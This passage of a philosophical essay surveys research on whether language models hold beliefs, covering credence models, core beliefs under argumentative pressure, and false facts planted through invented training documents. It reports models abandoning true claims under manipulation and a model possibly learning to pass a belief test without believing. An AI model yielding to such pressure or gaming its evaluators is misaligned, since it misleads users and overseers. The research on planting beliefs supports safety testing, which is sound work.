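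A model with degree of belief z = 0.6 and threshold τ = 1/3 has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for z and 0.5 for τ, a ratio of 3. If it has no general leaning (α = 0), the odds of acting are 3 to 1 when β = 1, a probability of 0.75, and 3⁴ = 81 to 1 when β = 4, a probability of about 0.99. If z is 0.2, below the threshold, the probability of acting is 0.33 when β = 1 and 0.06 when β = 4. As β grows, the probability of acting approaches 1 when the model's degree of belief is above the threshold and 0 when it is below.

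Smolin and Wilder use this formula to test predictions about new framings. In their main analysis, each kind of decision has its own α and β, but a higher z must never make the model less likely to act. Without such restrictions, the test would show nothing, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any pattern of behaviour.

For each new case, they estimated the hidden number z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

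They then fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, or fitted it to two areas and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for weaker ones, because many of the weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. People do this too, and in a person we might call it caution about betting rather than a defect in their beliefs.

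In the best models, the answer to the single prompt asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. This is relevant to Keeling and Street's doubt about whether asking a model for its confidence measures anything. The reported probability may not be a credence in the full sense, but in these models it correlates with their decisions.

### What the single number leaves out

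Smolin and Wilder's definition keeps the link between belief and action and requires that answers fit together. It drops the requirement of a stored inner cause and doesn't address changing one's mind in light of evidence. It also doesn't require truth, so a model that was badly wrong about every patient could pass if its decisions matched its mistaken estimates. Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't count such estimates as beliefs until the model had shown that it was right about settled matters.

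A kidney-risk calculator might also pass such a test. It would compute a score from the patient's profile and compare it with a given threshold, so a single number would predict its choices perfectly. Few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The language models do this in three unrelated areas and from instructions in plain English, which makes the comparison with a believer much more natural. But every task had a yes-or-no unknown and called for one decision at a time, and the model never had to respond to counterarguments or carry out a long plan.

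The method can also help with the dispute about who the believer is. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times without naming a probability. From each piece of reasoning they continued the conversation five times independently, asking each copy for a number. With 30 cases, this gave

30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers

for each model in each area. Typically about half the variation among answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the copy had inherited.

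A further test used answers from one line of reasoning to predict answers from another about the same case. This worked to some extent, but answers from the same line of reasoning usually predicted better, sometimes much better. So a model's weights seem to give all its copies similar starting opinions, and each conversation then moves away from them. If one copy of the library assistant reasoned its way to "six" and another to "eight", it would be more informative to assign each its own degree of belief than to treat their average as what "the model" believes.

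### Beliefs under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) deliberately run the test that the library user ran by accident. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it, whether or not it is held with special certainty. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would undermine all counting and measurement, while learning that a friend has moved house would change few other beliefs. They expect a believer to keep a core belief even when unable to answer an argument against it. For example, most people who lose a debate with a clever sceptic still believe the earth is round.

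Sokol and colleagues chose five falsehoods: that the earth is flat, that the moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. After a model rejected a falsehood, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model had only repeated its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its style of arguing. The user never offered any evidence about the shape of the earth or the capital of Spain. The researchers counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

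All eight models tested in October 2025 gave way to appeals to the relationship alone, typically within three to eight turns. By February 2026, some of the eight successor models identified such appeals as manipulation and refused. These models gave way later in the conversation, after the user argued that a system that can't check its own reasoning without going in a circle has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim.

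These results show that the models could give way, but not how often they did, because Sokol and colleagues looked for at least one failure in five runs and adapted their prompts until they found arguments that worked. They did not test any people. Developers have released newer models since February.

It is also hard to tell whether a model that comes to accept a false claim has changed its view or is playing along. After accepting that the earth was flat, GPT-4o described the horizon as an edge and the sun as a lamp moving across a ceiling, which reads like the opening of a story. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as a hypothesis, but a model could obey in words only. I would like to know whether the same model, if asked a moment later to plan a flight from London to Tokyo, would still plan the route for a round earth.

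Helton requires that evidence be able to change a belief, and Sokol and colleagues expect a core belief not to change without evidence. A good believer would meet both demands. But a belief about a library's closing time is not a core belief for anyone, so the fact that the assistant gave up its answer of "six" doesn't show that it would give up its beliefs about arithmetic.

Consistency over a longer exchange may not improve as models get bigger. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so the score measures consistency rather than knowledge. Scores rose with further training on code and mathematics but not with size alone, although the models with this training also made more logical errors. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with capability, but they measured separate answers to one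 case, and capability depends on more than size.

### Facts that researchers plant

The most thorough tests of stability start with a fact that researchers plant in the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried three methods: stating the false fact in the prompt, editing the part of the network that stores the true one, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treat the false fact as true.

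They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. Generality is whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what a bakery spends on maintenance. Robustness is whether the model maintains the fact under scrutiny and debate. The third part is whether the model represents the fact as it represents genuine knowledge, which they tested with probes.

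Direct editing worked poorly. The other two methods gave mixed results:

| Planted fact | Applied in related tasks | Survives challenge | Standard probe reads it as true | Stricter probe tells it from real knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Yes, unless absurd | Often not | Yes, unless absurd | Yes |
| Trained in: a plausible recent event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Trained in: an absurd claim, such as a false law of gravity | Less often | Often not | Less often | Yes |

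Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted ones. For the stricter probe, they planted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in a smaller model and added twenty facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one. They were looking for any signal that would mark the planted falsehoods as false and still mark real truths as true.

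Even when the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the planted facts. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference. Similarly, a person might remember a surprising fact differently from a dull one but believe both.

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. We would hesitate to say whether a person who did this believed the law, much as people hesitate to say whether Ben believes the bridge is closed when he has read that it is and still drives towards it. "Depth" at least lets a researcher record how far the belief goes without having to decide whether the model believes the law. The measure leaves out how the belief arose, since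 a model can score well without having had a reason for the belief.

### Training a model to pass the test

Sutradhar and Roger want to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. This would be useful for safety tests, because a model that thinks it is not being tested may behave as it would in normal use. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. They then gave the model new facts.

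The "belief rate" is the share of responses that use the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were less firm than those of a model trained on only one fact, and the models abandoned them more often when a user pushed back.

In one respect the belief rate is stricter than the ordinary notion. Someone who says "the notice on the door says it closes at six" may well believe that it does. The original model often answered in line with the fact but named its source, and Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because the model might only be following instructions.

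They also examined the models' internal activity with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle layers into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". A false fact in the prompt brought up many such words in the original model, but in the trained model it brought up about as few as a true fact did.

Next they rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that it had become harder to trust, since the model might have learned to pass the test without believing more deeply. This warning is hard to reconcile with their definition. If believing a fact is only behaving as if one believed it, a model that passes in every situation does believe it. They may mean only that the model would fail in situations they haven't tried. But they use the lens to find out whether the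 model "actually believes" the facts or has just learned to follow them, so they seem to have kept something of the ordinary notion, on which behaviour is evidence of belief but can be misleading.

### One assistant, several verdicts

Suppose that after the library assistant says "eight", researchers run all these tests on it. A probe shows that the network still marks "the library closes at six" as true, and editing that state changes the schedule. The reminder is still set for five. But when the researchers ask how likely it is that the library closes at eight, the assistant answers 90%.

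The assistant may well still believe "six" by Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, since the marked state guides what the assistant does. Smolin and Wilder's method gives no clear answer, because no single value of z predicts both the 90% and the reminder well. The belief was shallow by Slocum and colleagues' standards, because the assistant dropped what it had said after a mild challenge. A probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* would have returned "eight" just before the assistant said it.

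These verdicts can all be correct, because they serve different purposes. An auditor who suspects the assistant of telling users what they want to hear needs the inner marking, because she doubts what it says. Someone deciding whether to let it book appointments needs to predict its choices, and a user who argues with it needs to know how easily it gives way. For each of them, a definition succeeds if describing the assistant in terms of belief helps with the task.

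That kind of success doesn't show that the assistant believes anything unless belief consists in whatever the test measures. An interpretationist can add that assumption to Smolin and Wilder's results, and a representationalist can add it to Mendozza and Søgaard's, but neither set of results supports it. Smolin and Wilder say this about their own findings.

Failures can be more decisive. If no number had predicted the models' choices, interpretationists would have had to stop ascribing degrees of belief to them in these tasks. If careful probes kept finding nothing that tracks truth and guides behaviour, a representationalist, as Viktor might be, would have good reason to deny that the models have beliefs. The strongest current models have passed the behavioural test, and large models have done reasonably well on the internal one. If the probability, the schedule and the probe had all pointed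 to six before the user objected, Viktor could still deny that the assistant believed it, but he would have to say what further evidence he needed.
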